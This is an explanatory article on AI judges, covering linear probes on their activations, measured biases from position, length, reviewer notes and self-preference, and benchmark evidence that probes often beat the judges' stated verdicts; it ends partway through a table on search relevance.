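# Reading an AI judge's activations when its stated verdict is biased

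## AI judges, activations and probes

An AI judge is a language model that evaluates text, usually an answer written by another language model. Developers turned to AI judges because open-ended answers have no answer key and human graders are slow and expensive. In an early systematic test, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4's verdicts with several thousand human votes. GPT-4 agreed with the human votes more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

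Judges work in two main formats. In pairwise comparison, the judge receives a question and two answers and outputs which answer is better, or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it receives one answer and outputs a score, often against a rubric, a written list of criteria such as coherence or accuracy. Zheng and colleagues point out that each format has drawbacks. In pairwise comparison, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, so ten systems make 45 pairs and twenty make 190. Single-answer grading avoids this growth, but it can miss small differences between two answers, and its scores tend to change when the judge model changes.

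Evaluators use judges' verdicts to rank models. Developers also use judges to label preference data (pairs of answers with one marked as better), then train a new model to favour the marked answers. In reinforcement learning, a judge's score can serve directly as the reward, the number that training pushes upward. Random mistakes do limited harm in a ranking because they partly average out. A consistent bias towards longer answers is worse in training, because the new model learns to write longer answers.

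The order, length and style of answers can all shift an AI judge's verdict. Zheng and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge answers to ten maths questions, each in both orders, and in 14 of the 20 judgments it accepted a wrong answer as correct. They give an example of an elementary problem that GPT-4 solved when asked separately but misjudged when shown two candidate answers. Since the model could solve the problem, it may be possible to find a better judgment than its stated verdict somewhere between the input and the output.

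### From text to activations

Almost all current language models are transformers. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) explains how they work using the phrase "Mike Trout plays for the". The model splits the phrase into tokens, here one per word, and replaces each token with a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. At each position, a layer uses the vector there and information from earlier positions to compute an update, which it adds to the vector. The running total at a position is called the residual stream. Because layers only add to it, a contribution from layer 5 is still in the sum at layer 30 unless a layer in between cancels it. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at "the" into a probability for every possible next token, and "Angels" should get a high one.

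Information passes only from earlier positions to later ones, so the vector at "plays" can include information from "Mike" and "Trout" but not from "for". Only the vector at the last position can include information from the whole text, so researchers usually examine that one.

When a language model acts as a judge, its next token is the verdict. In *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025) show a model two items, ask which is (say) more coherent, and compare the probabilities of the tokens "1" and "2". The model computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, before it produces these probabilities. Mistral-Small-24B, one of the judges in Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), *Opening LLM Judges*, has 40 layers and a residual stream 5,120 numbers wide, which makes about 200,000 activations at the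 last position alone.

### What a linear probe computes

A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as its input and predicts some property of the text. The model stays unchanged, and the probe has no access to the text itself. Most probes in this field are linear. They multiply each number in the activation by a weight, add up the products and convert the sum to a probability:

P(y = 1) = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

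In this formula, h is the activation, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The label y might be 1 when people preferred the first answer and 0 when they preferred the second. Fitting the probe means choosing w and b so that the probabilities match the labels on a set of examples.

A real probe uses thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same with two. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and fitting gave w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5. For the activation (1.5, 0.5), the sum is 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, and sigmoid(2) is 0.88, so the probe selects the first answer. For (0.2, 1.0), the sum is 0.4 − 1.0 − 0.5 = −1.1, which gives 0.25, so the probe selects the second. The weights also define a direction in the plane of possible activations. Moving an activation along (2, −1) raises the probability, while moving it at right angles, along (1, 2), leaves the probability unchanged. For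 example, moving from (1.5, 0.5) to (2.5, 2.5) still gives 0.88.

A probe on a residual stream 5,120 numbers wide has 5,121 adjustable parameters, enough to fit a few hundred examples perfectly even if the labels are random. Accuracy on the fitting data therefore means very little, so researchers score a probe on held-out data, which are examples not used in the fitting. Maiya and colleagues split each dataset into random halves, one for fitting and one for testing. A stricter test holds out a whole subject, so that a probe fitted on statements about cities and animals has to classify statements about chemical elements.

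Accuracy depends on a cut-off, normally 0.5, so a probe that ranks cases well can still have low accuracy if its cut-off is in the wrong place. AUROC doesn't use a cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. For example, suppose three positive cases score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two negative ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The positive case scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value near 0 means the ranking is almost perfectly reversed, so the scores still contain information that separates the cases. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.006 in one experiment.

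### Changing the activations

Probing reads a model's activations without changing them. Researchers can also intervene by altering the activations while the model runs and observing how the output changes. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the residual stream or subtracts it. Ablation deletes a component or a direction entirely, and patching copies in activations from a run on a different input.

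In the toy example, adding half of (2, −1) to the activation (0.2, 1.0) gives (1.2, 0.5), which raises the probe's probability from 0.25 to 0.80. The model's own output may not change, because the later layers may not respond to that direction at all. Finding out requires running the model with the altered activation.

### From truth probes to judges

Probing is older than today's chatbots. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that between about 2016 and 2019, researchers used probes to catalogue what language networks encode, such as syntactic categories and sentence length. They add that the field still has to be careful about what it concludes from the mere presence of information.

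Research on AI judges grew out of a later question, whether activations separate true statements from false ones. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, trained a probe without labels. They had each model process every question twice, once with "yes" filled in and once with "no", and searched for a direction in the activations along which the two versions received confident and opposite truth values. Averaged over ten datasets and five models, the probe answered 71.2% of questions correctly, against 67.2% for the models' own outputs after a correction for favoring one answer. When they put wrongly answered questions in front of the prompt, the accuracy of UnifiedQA's stated answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's stayed above 82%. The misleading prefix had little effect on most of the other models, so this result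 depends on one model.

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, used labelled statements to train a small neural network instead of a linear probe. They trained it on five topics and tested it on a sixth, with an average accuracy of 71% to 83% depending on the model. Prompting one of those models to label the same statements did barely better than chance. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the method and found that it failed on sentences containing a negation. They also object that training favours any feature that correlates with truth in the training statements, which may not be truth itself.

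Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, answered part of the objection by using cleaner data made up of simple statements, such as which country a city is in. They found that true and false statements separate linearly in the larger LLaMA-2 models. They could not distinguish "true" from "commonly believed", because their statements were all uncontroversial. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, offer one possible explanation for why this separation forms. In their training data, true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false near false, so a model that separates the two predicts the next words better. They reproduced the effect in a one-layer transformer, which first memorised individual facts and later learned to separate true from false.

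From 2025, researchers applied the method to judging, a small step because "answer 1 is better" is itself a statement that can be right or wrong. Maiya and colleagues fitted probes on models from four families and reported that the probes agreed with human raters more closely than the same models' stated choices did. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, extended the idea to judges that score one answer at a time. Mukherjee and Sitaram then studied 64 openly available models using 14 datasets, and ran interventions on 41 of the judges. A probe on a judge's activations yields its own judgment, the internal readout. When this readout is more accurate than the stated verdict, they call the difference in accuracy the internal–output gap.

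### Decodable, influential, used

It is tempting to describe such a gap by saying that the judge knew the right answer and gave the wrong one. Mukherjee and Sitaram separate three claims which that sentence runs together:

- The correct judgment is decodable: a probe can predict it from the activations.
- The activations are causally influential: changing them changes the verdict.
- The judge used the information: it played a part in producing this verdict, in an ordinary run that nobody had tampered with.

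A judge's activations can contain information that the judge does not use, even when changing that information would alter its verdicts. Suppose a judge's activation holds two numbers, the first tracking which answer is correct and the second tracking which is longer, and the output depends only on the second. A probe on the first number would be highly accurate, but changing that number would never alter a verdict. Now suppose the output also responds to the first number, but only above 5, while in normal operation the number stays between −1 and 1. A probe can still decode the number, and adding 10 to it flips verdicts, but the judge has not used it in any verdict it gave without intervention.

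Real models show the first kind of separation. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) studied BERT, an early transformer that predicts words from their context. The researchers fitted a linear probe for a grammatical property, removed the probe's direction from the final activations, and fitted a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until no probe did better than always guessing the most common label, then measured how well BERT still predicted words. For coarse parts of speech (noun, verb and so on), the original probe was 92% accurate, and erasing the information lowered word prediction accuracy from 94% to 62%. Removing an equal number of random directions lowered it by only about four points. Probes for the beginnings and ends of phrases were also good, at 85% and 83%, compared with about 59% for always guessing the most common label. But erasing that information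 did not reduce word prediction accuracy, which was 94.0% before and 94.2% and 94.3% after. Across all six properties, probe accuracy had no detectable relation to how much the erasure reduced word prediction accuracy.

The experiment tested only the last stage of the network, and BERT may well use phrase boundaries earlier. When the experimenters hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, the same erasures lowered performance by 0.8 and 1.5 points. The erasing method was also imprecise. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared it with two newer ones and found that in two of three cases random removals did more harm than the targeted one. Where erasure hurt performance, part of the damage may therefore have come from losing other information. This problem casts less doubt on the cases where performance stayed intact.

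A probe's accuracy is also an unsafe guide to how well its direction will steer a model. Marks and Tegmark built two kinds of probe from the same statements about cities. One used the logistic formula above, and the other took the average activation of the true statements minus the average of the false ones. Both classified a separate set of statements, translations of Spanish words, with very similar accuracy. They then added or subtracted each direction while LLaMA-2-13B labelled those translations as true or false. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model labelled false statements true as confidently as it did genuine truths, or the reverse. The logistic direction scored 0.13 for turning false into true and 0.19 for turning true into false, while the difference of averages scored 0.77 and 0.90. Most of that gap disappeared in the 70-billion-parameter model, so results from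 one model may not carry over to another.

One of Marks and Tegmark's controls bears on the third claim. A direction built from likely and unlikely text, with no factual statements in it, also moved the smaller model's labels, scoring 0.70 and 0.54. They suspect this happened because likely translations are nearly always true. An intervention that changes the output does not identify the property responsible, let alone show that the model relies on that property without the intervention.

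For judges, Mukherjee and Sitaram present evidence for the first two claims and leave the third open. The first two turned out to describe separate characteristics of a judge. Across 39 judges, how early in the network an intervention could flip the verdict was unrelated to how much a probe improved on the verdict (a correlation of 0.06). They argue that practical applications do not need the third claim, which seems right for many purposes. Someone who wants more accurate preference labels can test the probe's labels against human ones without knowing how the judge reached its verdict. But a probe's accuracy cannot support an accusation that the judge had the right answer and suppressed it.

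## Measuring how far the verdict is biased

People often prefer longer answers, sometimes for good reason, so high scores for long answers don't by themselves show that a judge is biased towards length. How well length alone predicts the human label (the surface-confound score) also varies between datasets. To separate a surface feature from quality, experimenters change the feature and leave the answer's content alone.

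### Altering one feature at a time

The experimenter takes a set of answers and makes a second version of each, altered in one surface feature such as tone, length or a note about the author. The judge scores both versions separately. The experimenter then subtracts each original score from the altered one and tests whether the average difference is zero. If s(x) is the score for an input x, T is the alteration and E is the average over inputs, an unbiased judge satisfies

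E[s(T(x))] = E[s(x)]

Suppose a judge gives eight answers the scores 7, 6, 8, 5, 6, 7, 4 and 6. When a note says that nobody has reviewed them, the same answers get 6, 6, 7, 4, 6, 5, 4 and 5. The differences average −0.75 and have a standard deviation of 0.71. Dividing that by the square root of 8 gives a standard error of 0.25, so the average is three standard errors below zero. If the note had no effect, chance would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time. Comparing the two sets of scores without pairing them would give a standard error of 0.58, and the same drop would be hard to tell from noise. Pairing reduces the standard error because it removes the differences in quality between answers.

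Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, automated an early version of this test. They had a language model rewrite answers according to written rules, and treated any change in the judge's verdict as a sign of bias. One changed verdict is weak evidence if the judge's output varies from run to run, so later work averages over many pairs.

### Swapping the order of two answers

Position is the easiest feature to test in a pairwise comparison because the answers don't need to be rewritten. The experimenter runs each pair twice, swapping the order of the answers, and counts reversals, which are pairs where the judge picks a different answer the second time.

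Reversals can come from indecision as well as from position bias. Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs in both orders and reverses its verdict on 20 of them. If it has no preference for either position, it should pick the first answer shown both times in about ten of those pairs, and the second answer shown both times in the other ten. If it picks the first in 16 pairs and the second in 4, it probably favours whichever answer comes first, since a judge with no position preference would produce a split at least this uneven with a probability of only about 0.012.

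Order-averaging corrects for this bias by averaging the judge's probabilities from the two runs. Suppose the judge gives answer A a probability of 0.80 when A comes first. When B comes first, the judge gives B a probability of 0.55, which leaves 0.45 for A. The two runs disagree about the winner, but the average for A is (0.80 + 0.45)/2 = 0.625, so A wins.

A simple model shows what the averaging does. Let q be the judge's preference for A over B and let b be its preference for the first position, both in log-odds (the logarithm of p/(1 − p)). Then:

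- With A first, the probability of A is sigmoid(q + b).
- With A second, the probability of A is sigmoid(q − b).

In the example, q is 0.59 and b is 0.79, so position affects this judge's verdict more than the difference between the answers does. The average of the two probabilities is above 0.5 exactly when q is above zero, whatever the size of b. Order-averaging therefore picks the answer the judge would pick without position bias. It doesn't recover the confidence the judge would have without that bias, which is sigmoid(0.59), or 0.64. If b were 4, the two probabilities would be 0.99 and 0.03, and their average would be only 0.51.

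Order-averaging doubles the number of runs and has no effect on biases that don't depend on an answer's position, such as a preference for longer answers.

### Seven features and seven judges

Ye and colleagues list twelve biases, including position bias and self-preference, the tendency of a judge to favour its own answers. Irrelevant details can also distract judges, such as a remark that one answer's author loves pasta. Judges may overlook faulty reasoning when the final result is right, or change their verdict depending on whether the prompt asks them to reason first. The remaining seven biases correspond closely to the features that *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested on a much larger scale.

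Xu and colleagues took 500 questions from each of nine benchmarks, on subjects ranging from school maths to medical research and social stereotypes. For each of the 4,500 questions, one of six language models wrote an answer. The researchers then edited every answer in seven ways, each with a favourable and an unfavourable version. This produced 31,500 favourable versions and 31,500 unfavourable ones. Seven judges scored the answers from 1 to 10.

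One of the original answers concludes that a man lying on moss and looking up at trees is in a forest. All fourteen altered versions reach the same conclusion. The table describes the edits and gives the average change in the score that Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave the answers. The model's average score for the unaltered answers was 5.84.

| Surface feature | Favourable edit | Change | Unfavourable edit | Change |
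|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' opinion | Note that most reviewers rated the answer highly | −0.46 | Note that most reviewers disliked it | −1.56 |
| Author's identity | Author from a group that the researchers class as positively perceived | −0.19 | Author described as an extremist | −0.94 |
| Citations | Plausible academic reference | +0.02 | "Citation needed" marks and a note that no source supports the claims | −0.79 |
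| Length | Slightly longer wording | +0.16 | Shorter wording | −0.60 |
| Revision | Note that the answer has had careful revision | +0.77 | Note that it is raw AI output | −0.57 |
| Stated source | "GPT-4" in front of the answer | +0.01 | "GPT-2" in front of the answer | −0.38 |
| Tone | Neutral, scholarly wording | +0.17 | Emotional, scornful wording | −0.07 |

Six of the seven unfavourable edits clearly lowered the score, while only the note about careful revision raised it by much. Even praise from reviewers lowered it, so part of the 1.56-point penalty for bad reviews may come from the presence of any note about reviewers. The scores with good and bad reviews differ by 1.10 points, which is a better estimate of how much the reported opinion matters. The two notes about revision moved the score in opposite directions, so the judge doesn't mark down every answer with a note attached.

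The effects vary widely by subject, which the averages don't show. Bad reviews lowered scores by 2.46 points on everyday common-sense questions and 1.03 on medical ones. The missing citations lowered scores more on medical questions (1.25 points) than on common-sense ones (0.42). Calling the author an extremist lowered scores by about two points on a benchmark about social stereotypes, compared with 0.55 on school maths. An evaluator who measures a judge's bias on one kind of question can't assume it will be the same size on another.

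Xu and colleagues compared the seven judges using only the test portion of their data. The unfavourable edits lowered scores by an average of 0.85 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.36 for GPT-4.1, and between 0.55 and 0.94 for the other five judges. The favourable edits raised scores by 0.24 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.02 for GPT-4.1. Those two gains exclude the notes about good reviews and the author's identity, which had lowered scores. With all seven features and all the data, Llama's average gain falls to 0.07.

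These figures also depend on the prompt. Xu and colleagues told the judges to be very strict and to reserve scores of 7 or higher for exceptional answers, partly to rule out a ceiling effect. Under a lenient prompt, GPT-4.1 gave the unaltered answers 8.46 on average, which left little room for favourable edits to raise the score. The strict prompt brought the average down to 5.27, and favourable edits still added almost nothing. The penalty for unfavourable edits was twice as large under the lenient prompt, at 0.75 points. Asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step before scoring did not help. The penalty was then 0.86 points under the lenient prompt and 0.35 under the strict one.

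### Checking that the edits left quality alone

If shortening an answer also makes it worse, a lower score is correct. Xu and colleagues therefore asked six computer science graduate students to compare original and edited answers, using 250 pairs for length and 250 for tone. Three students rated each pair on factual consistency, logic, completeness and overall quality, on a scale where 3 meant the two answers were equally good. Every average was within 0.06 of 3, and the lowest was 2.94, for overall quality after a change in length.

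A small study can fail to detect a real difference, so the researchers also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out an average at least 0.3 points away from 3. The data ruled this out for every rating, including those for reviewers' opinion, citations, author's identity and revision.

This is good evidence that the edits to length and tone did no harm. It is weaker evidence about the notes, because the students saw both versions together and could tell that the answer was the same, while the judge scored each version alone. A person who saw only one answer, with a note saying that most reviewers disliked it, might also mark it down, and that could be reasonable if they couldn't check the answer.

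The differences between subjects give this explanation mixed support. A judge that uses notes as evidence should rely on them most where it is least able to check the answer. The penalty for missing citations fits this pattern, since it was largest on medical questions. But the penalty for bad reviews was largest on common-sense questions, where a judge should hardly need other people's opinions. The effect of the citation marks may therefore be partly a sensible use of evidence, but the effect of the reviews is harder to defend.

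### Judges of their own work

Self-preference is difficult to study with paired inputs. An experimenter can put another author's name on the same text, but a judge may favour its own style even when no author is named. Rewriting the style changes the answer, and the judge's own answers may also be better. According to *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), earlier studies still found the preference after accounting for quality, but they did not directly manipulate its possible causes. A model might favour its own answers only because they are in a style it rates highly, whoever uses it.

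Telling whether such a preference is a mistake requires an outside standard of quality. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) uses the standard that Epoch AI, a research group, expects of its employees. None of six recent models met it on tasks drawn from the group's own work. By that standard, a model that preferred its own output to an employee's acceptable work would be making a mistake.

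An earlier round of the project shows that the difference in quality can be easy to see. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch's graphics and asked it to design a new one. Its chart was cluttered, while an Epoch designer's was clean and simple. Epoch set the standard, so the comparison on open-ended tasks like this depends partly on Epoch's taste.

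Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, who found that greater capability did not reduce judges' preference for their own output and could make it worse. But *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026) found that judges favoured their own model family only slightly in an experiment with stories.

### From a shifted score to a wrong verdict

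Whether a biased score produces a wrong verdict depends on how close the answers are and whether the surface feature differs between them. Suppose a judge would score two answers 7 and 5, but a note about bad reviews takes 1.56 points off the better one. The better answer still wins, 5.44 to 5. If the original scores were 6 and 5, the same note would leave the better answer at 4.44, and the worse one would win. If both answers carried the note and lost the same amount, their order would stay the same.

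Training is more sensitive to bias because the reward depends on the score itself, even when there is no second answer to compare. A model trained on Llama-3.1-8B's scores could gain about three quarters of a point by claiming that its answer was carefully revised.

An average shift of zero doesn't show that a judge is reliable either. If an edit raises half the scores by one point and lowers the rest by one point, the average shift is zero although every score has moved. A judge can also be stable but wrong, for example if it gives a faulty proof 8 out of 10 both with and without the note. When a score does move, it may move closer to the correct one. If a wrong answer starts at 8, a drop of 1.56 makes the score more accurate, even though the judge lowered it for a bad reason.

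Paired tests don't require knowing the correct answers, so an evaluator can run them on any collection of text. Measuring how often a judge is wrong requires outside labels, which can come from an answer key or from people, as in LLMBar, a dataset of answer pairs in which the worse answer often looks better.

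## Evidence that the activations hold a better answer

Researchers can score a model's stated answers and an internal readout against outside labels on the same questions to see which is right more often. Factual questions are a good place to start because they have an answer key, so the comparison doesn't depend on taste.

### Hidden knowledge

One wrong answer doesn't show that a model lacks a fact, because a different wording or a second attempt might bring out the right one. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, therefore measure knowledge by how well a model ranks many possible answers. For each question they collect plausible answers, label each one as correct or incorrect, and form every possible pair of a correct and an incorrect answer. A scoring function then gives every answer a number. Relative to that function, the model's knowledge of the fact is

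K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

This is the AUROC for a single question's answers, except that a tie counts as zero instead of half.

An external scoring function uses only the model's output token probabilities, while an internal one can also use its activations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal function has a higher average K than every external function, by more than chance would explain.

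The researchers tried three external functions: the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for the answer's length, and the probability that the model calls the answer correct when prompted to check it. The last is in effect an AI judge's stated verdict. Their internal function was a linear probe.

One question was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Two correct answers and four incorrect ones make eight pairs. The table shows three of the four sets of scores for Gemma 2 9B, a small open model.

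| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of calling it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **Pairs ranked correctly** | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

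When the model checks the answers, it scores "Volvo Buses" above three incorrect answers and level with "BMW Group", and it scores "Volvo" above two, so it ranks five of the eight pairs correctly. The probe ranks all eight correctly, but it gives every answer less than 0.5, so it would have rejected both correct answers if used as a yes-or-no classifier with the usual cut-off.

The full experiment used about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct one if it was missing. They trained the probe on 2,000 other questions. The probe achieved a higher K than the best external function for every model and every type of question, with an average relative gap of 40%. (A rise in K from 0.50 to 0.70 would be a relative gap of 40%.) The gap was 57%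 for Gemma but only 14% for Llama.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model had never produced it. Choosing the probe's highest-ranked answer from the 1,000 samples gave only 23.7% correct answers, compared with 21.2% for the model's default answer. Manually adding the correct answer to the candidates would have raised this to 32.0%. Because a probe can only choose among the answers it receives, missing candidates are a bigger limitation in question answering than in pairwise judging, where both answers are already in the prompt.

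### Missing facts or failed recall

Three external functions are a small sample of all the possible ones, and a better prompt might bring out the same facts. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, studied this possibility without using activations at all. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and tested 13 models on each fact in two ways:

- A model has stored the fact if it can supply the missing detail after reading the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it.
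- A model knows the fact if it can answer four questions about it without the passage. Two of the questions reverse the direction, for example by asking which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club instead of where Oasis played its first gig.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of the facts when they answered immediately. When models trained to reason did so before answering, they recalled 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, and only 5% to 20% of the facts they had not stored.

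The researchers suggest that what looks like hidden knowledge may be knowledge that a model expresses only in the right context. If so, a better prompt or more reasoning may also recover some of the information a probe finds. They also found that reversed questions were no harder than direct ones in multiple-choice form, so models could recognise answers they could not produce. Judging depends mostly on recognition, so failures of recall may matter less for a judge. Reasoning may not correct a judge's bias, however, since it did not reduce GPT-4.1's penalties for irrelevant edits in the tests by Xu and colleagues.

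### Fifty judges on LLMBar

Mukherjee and Sitaram ran the largest test of this idea on judges. Their main dataset is the adversarial part of LLMBar, where each item contains an instruction, two answers, and a human label marking which answer follows the instruction better. The worse answer looks better on the surface, often because it is longer.

The researchers ran 50 open judges on these items, including six models built specifically for judging. Average agreement with the human labels was:

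- 0.483 for the stated verdict
- 0.456 for the order-averaged verdict
- 0.758 for a probe on layer readouts
- 0.846 for a probe on the residual stream

A layer readout is the verdict the model would give if it stopped at that layer, obtained by applying the model's final output step to the residual stream at that point. The layer-readout probe learns how much weight to give each layer, while the residual-stream probe uses a compressed version of the residual-stream vector itself. Averaging the layer readouts without training gave only 0.461, so the better judgment was not readily available in the earlier layers' verdicts.

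About 72% of the judges scored below 0.5, although the median judge reached 0.89 on the easy part of LLMBar. Length explains some of the probes' success, because always choosing the shorter answer would score about 0.80. After the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the residual-stream probe still reached 0.686.

Removing position bias made the judges worse because, on this dataset, their other preferences favour the wrong answer more often than not. Position bias interferes with those preferences, and when position alone decides the verdict, the judge is right about half the time.

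Suppose position decides 40 of a judge's 100 verdicts, and 20 of those happen to be right. The judge also gets 28 of the other 60 right, for a total of 48. Order-averaging replaces the 40 verdicts with the judge's underlying preferences. If these preferences favour the right answer in only 18 of the 40 cases, the total falls to 46.

### Eight benchmarks

Mukherjee and Sitaram repeated the comparison on seven other sets of answer pairs, including users' votes in Chatbot Arena and safety comparisons in PKU-SafeRLHF. The table gives the average accuracy of the same 50 judges, and the last column shows how much the layer-readout probe gains over the stated verdict.

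| Benchmark | Stated verdict | Order-averaged | Layer-readout probe | Residual-stream probe | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, adversarial | 0.483 | 0.456 | 0.758 | 0.846 | +0.275 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.620 | 0.684 | 0.840 | 0.907 | +0.220 |
| RewardBench, easy | 0.690 | 0.815 | 0.868 | 0.879 | +0.178 |
| MT-Bench | 0.626 | 0.697 | 0.739 | 0.756 | +0.113 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.564 | 0.608 | 0.622 | 0.647 | +0.058 |
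| Chatbot Arena | 0.566 | 0.616 | 0.623 | 0.631 | +0.057 |
| JudgeBench | 0.516 | 0.545 | 0.540 | 0.548 | +0.024 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.551 | 0.582 | 0.563 | 0.555 | +0.012 |
| **Average** | 0.577 | 0.625 | 0.694 | 0.721 | +0.117 |

The layer-readout probe beats the stated verdict on every benchmark, by 0.117 on average. It beats the verdict in 89% of the 400 combinations of judge and benchmark, with a median gain of 0.075, and for all 50 judges when results are averaged over the eight benchmarks.

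The order-averaged verdict is a fairer baseline, because the probe also needs a run in each order. The probe's average gain falls to 0.069 over this baseline, and it does worse than the baseline on JudgeBench and HH-RLHF. Most of this gain comes from LLMBar and RewardBench 2, where length predicts the human label unusually well. The average gain on the other six benchmarks is only about 0.015.

The 50 judges also belong to 21 model families, and Qwen2.5 alone contributes six. If related models make similar mistakes, treating each judge as an independent test makes the result look more certain than it is. Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore repeated the analysis with families as the unit. They drew families at random, allowing repeats, and recalculated the average gain. They did this 20,000 times to see how much the gain varied.

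The estimated gain fell slightly, from 0.117 to 0.108, with a 95% interval from 0.089 to 0.127. The gain was positive in all 21 families, so it is unlikely that one family is responsible for the result. The interval for the gain excluded zero on seven of the eight benchmarks, all except HH-RLHF. The evidence is weaker for new kinds of questions, because there were only eight benchmarks and the gain varied greatly between them.

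The researchers also tried to get better verdicts without reading the model's activations, using six judges and four of the benchmarks. Telling the judge to ignore length and position raised average accuracy from 0.568 to 0.617. Taking the majority of five sampled verdicts gave 0.581, and the layer-readout probe reached 0.682. The better prompt improved accuracy, as Calderon and colleagues' explanation would predict, but by less than half as much as the probe did.

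### Probes with and without labels

Maiya and colleagues had reported a similar gap in 2025, using 15 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families with 0.5 to 123 billion parameters. In three of their six main datasets, the model judges which of two summaries or stories is better in some respect, such as coherence. The other three test common sense, for example by having the model choose the ending that fits a story.

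Like Burns and colleagues, they ran each question in two versions, here ending in "Choice 1" and "Choice 2". They then subtracted one version's final activation from the other's, which cancels most of what the two versions share. One kind of probe learned from human labels which differences went with the better choice. The other kind used no labels and took the direction along which the differences varied most, assuming that this direction tracks whether the choice in the prompt is right.

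The label-free probes agreed with people more closely than order-averaged prompting did in every test case except one, the smallest Qwen model. Within a family, a label-free probe on a small model almost always beat prompting a much larger one. On MT-Bench, both kinds of probe reached an F1 score of about 0.8. (F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of positive cases that the probe finds.)

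Training on 5,000 labelled examples often improved the results further, especially for text quality. Maiya and colleagues think this is because ratings of qualities such as empathy are more subjective, so the labels help a probe match the raters.

The researchers also fine-tuned three Gemma models on the same number of examples, training the judge itself to give better verdicts. They tried both full fine-tuning, which changes all the model's parameters, and LoRA, which uses less compute by training only a small set of added parameters. The labelled probes beat both methods at every model size, though by less on common sense. Each fine-tuning run passed through the data only once, and the researchers expect fine-tuning to overtake probes when labels are plentiful.

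Maiya and colleagues also tested probes on LLMBar. They trained the probes only on the ordinary parts of LLMBar and tested them on the adversarial parts. This is a harder test than Mukherjee and Sitaram's, who trained their probes on other adversarial examples. With Llama 3.1 70B, both the probes and the stated verdicts lost accuracy, but the probes lost less on all but one of the adversarial subsets.

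Another experiment suggests that the judges didn't rely on the directions these probes found. The researchers removed each probe's direction from every layer while five Gemma and Llama models judged MT-Bench answers. The models' F1 scores changed by no more than 0.03.

One explanation they offer is that the probe uses activations taken after the prompt has supplied a choice. It may therefore pick up how the model assesses a finished statement, which could differ from how it chooses an answer. Another is that several directions carry the same information, so removing one leaves the rest.

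### When the stated judgment wins

Probes don't always outperform the judge's stated verdicts on search relevance. Researchers use AI judges to decide whether a document is relevant to a query, then use those decisions to compare search systems. Bernardelle, Mohtadi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal*, tested six models on 54 queries and 11,386 passages, which human assessors had graded from 0 (irrelevant) to 3. The models gave their own grades, and the researchers trained probes to predict the human grades.

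The table shows Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In the first results column, a passage counts as relevant if its grade is at least 1, and in the second, if its grade is at least 2. The last column uses all four grades and penalises large disagreements more heavily. Each cell gives the probe's result first and the stated judgment's second.

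| Model | Grade 1 or higher | Grade 2 or higher | All four grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.354 / **0.381** | 0.272 / **0.333** | 0.395 / **0.430** |
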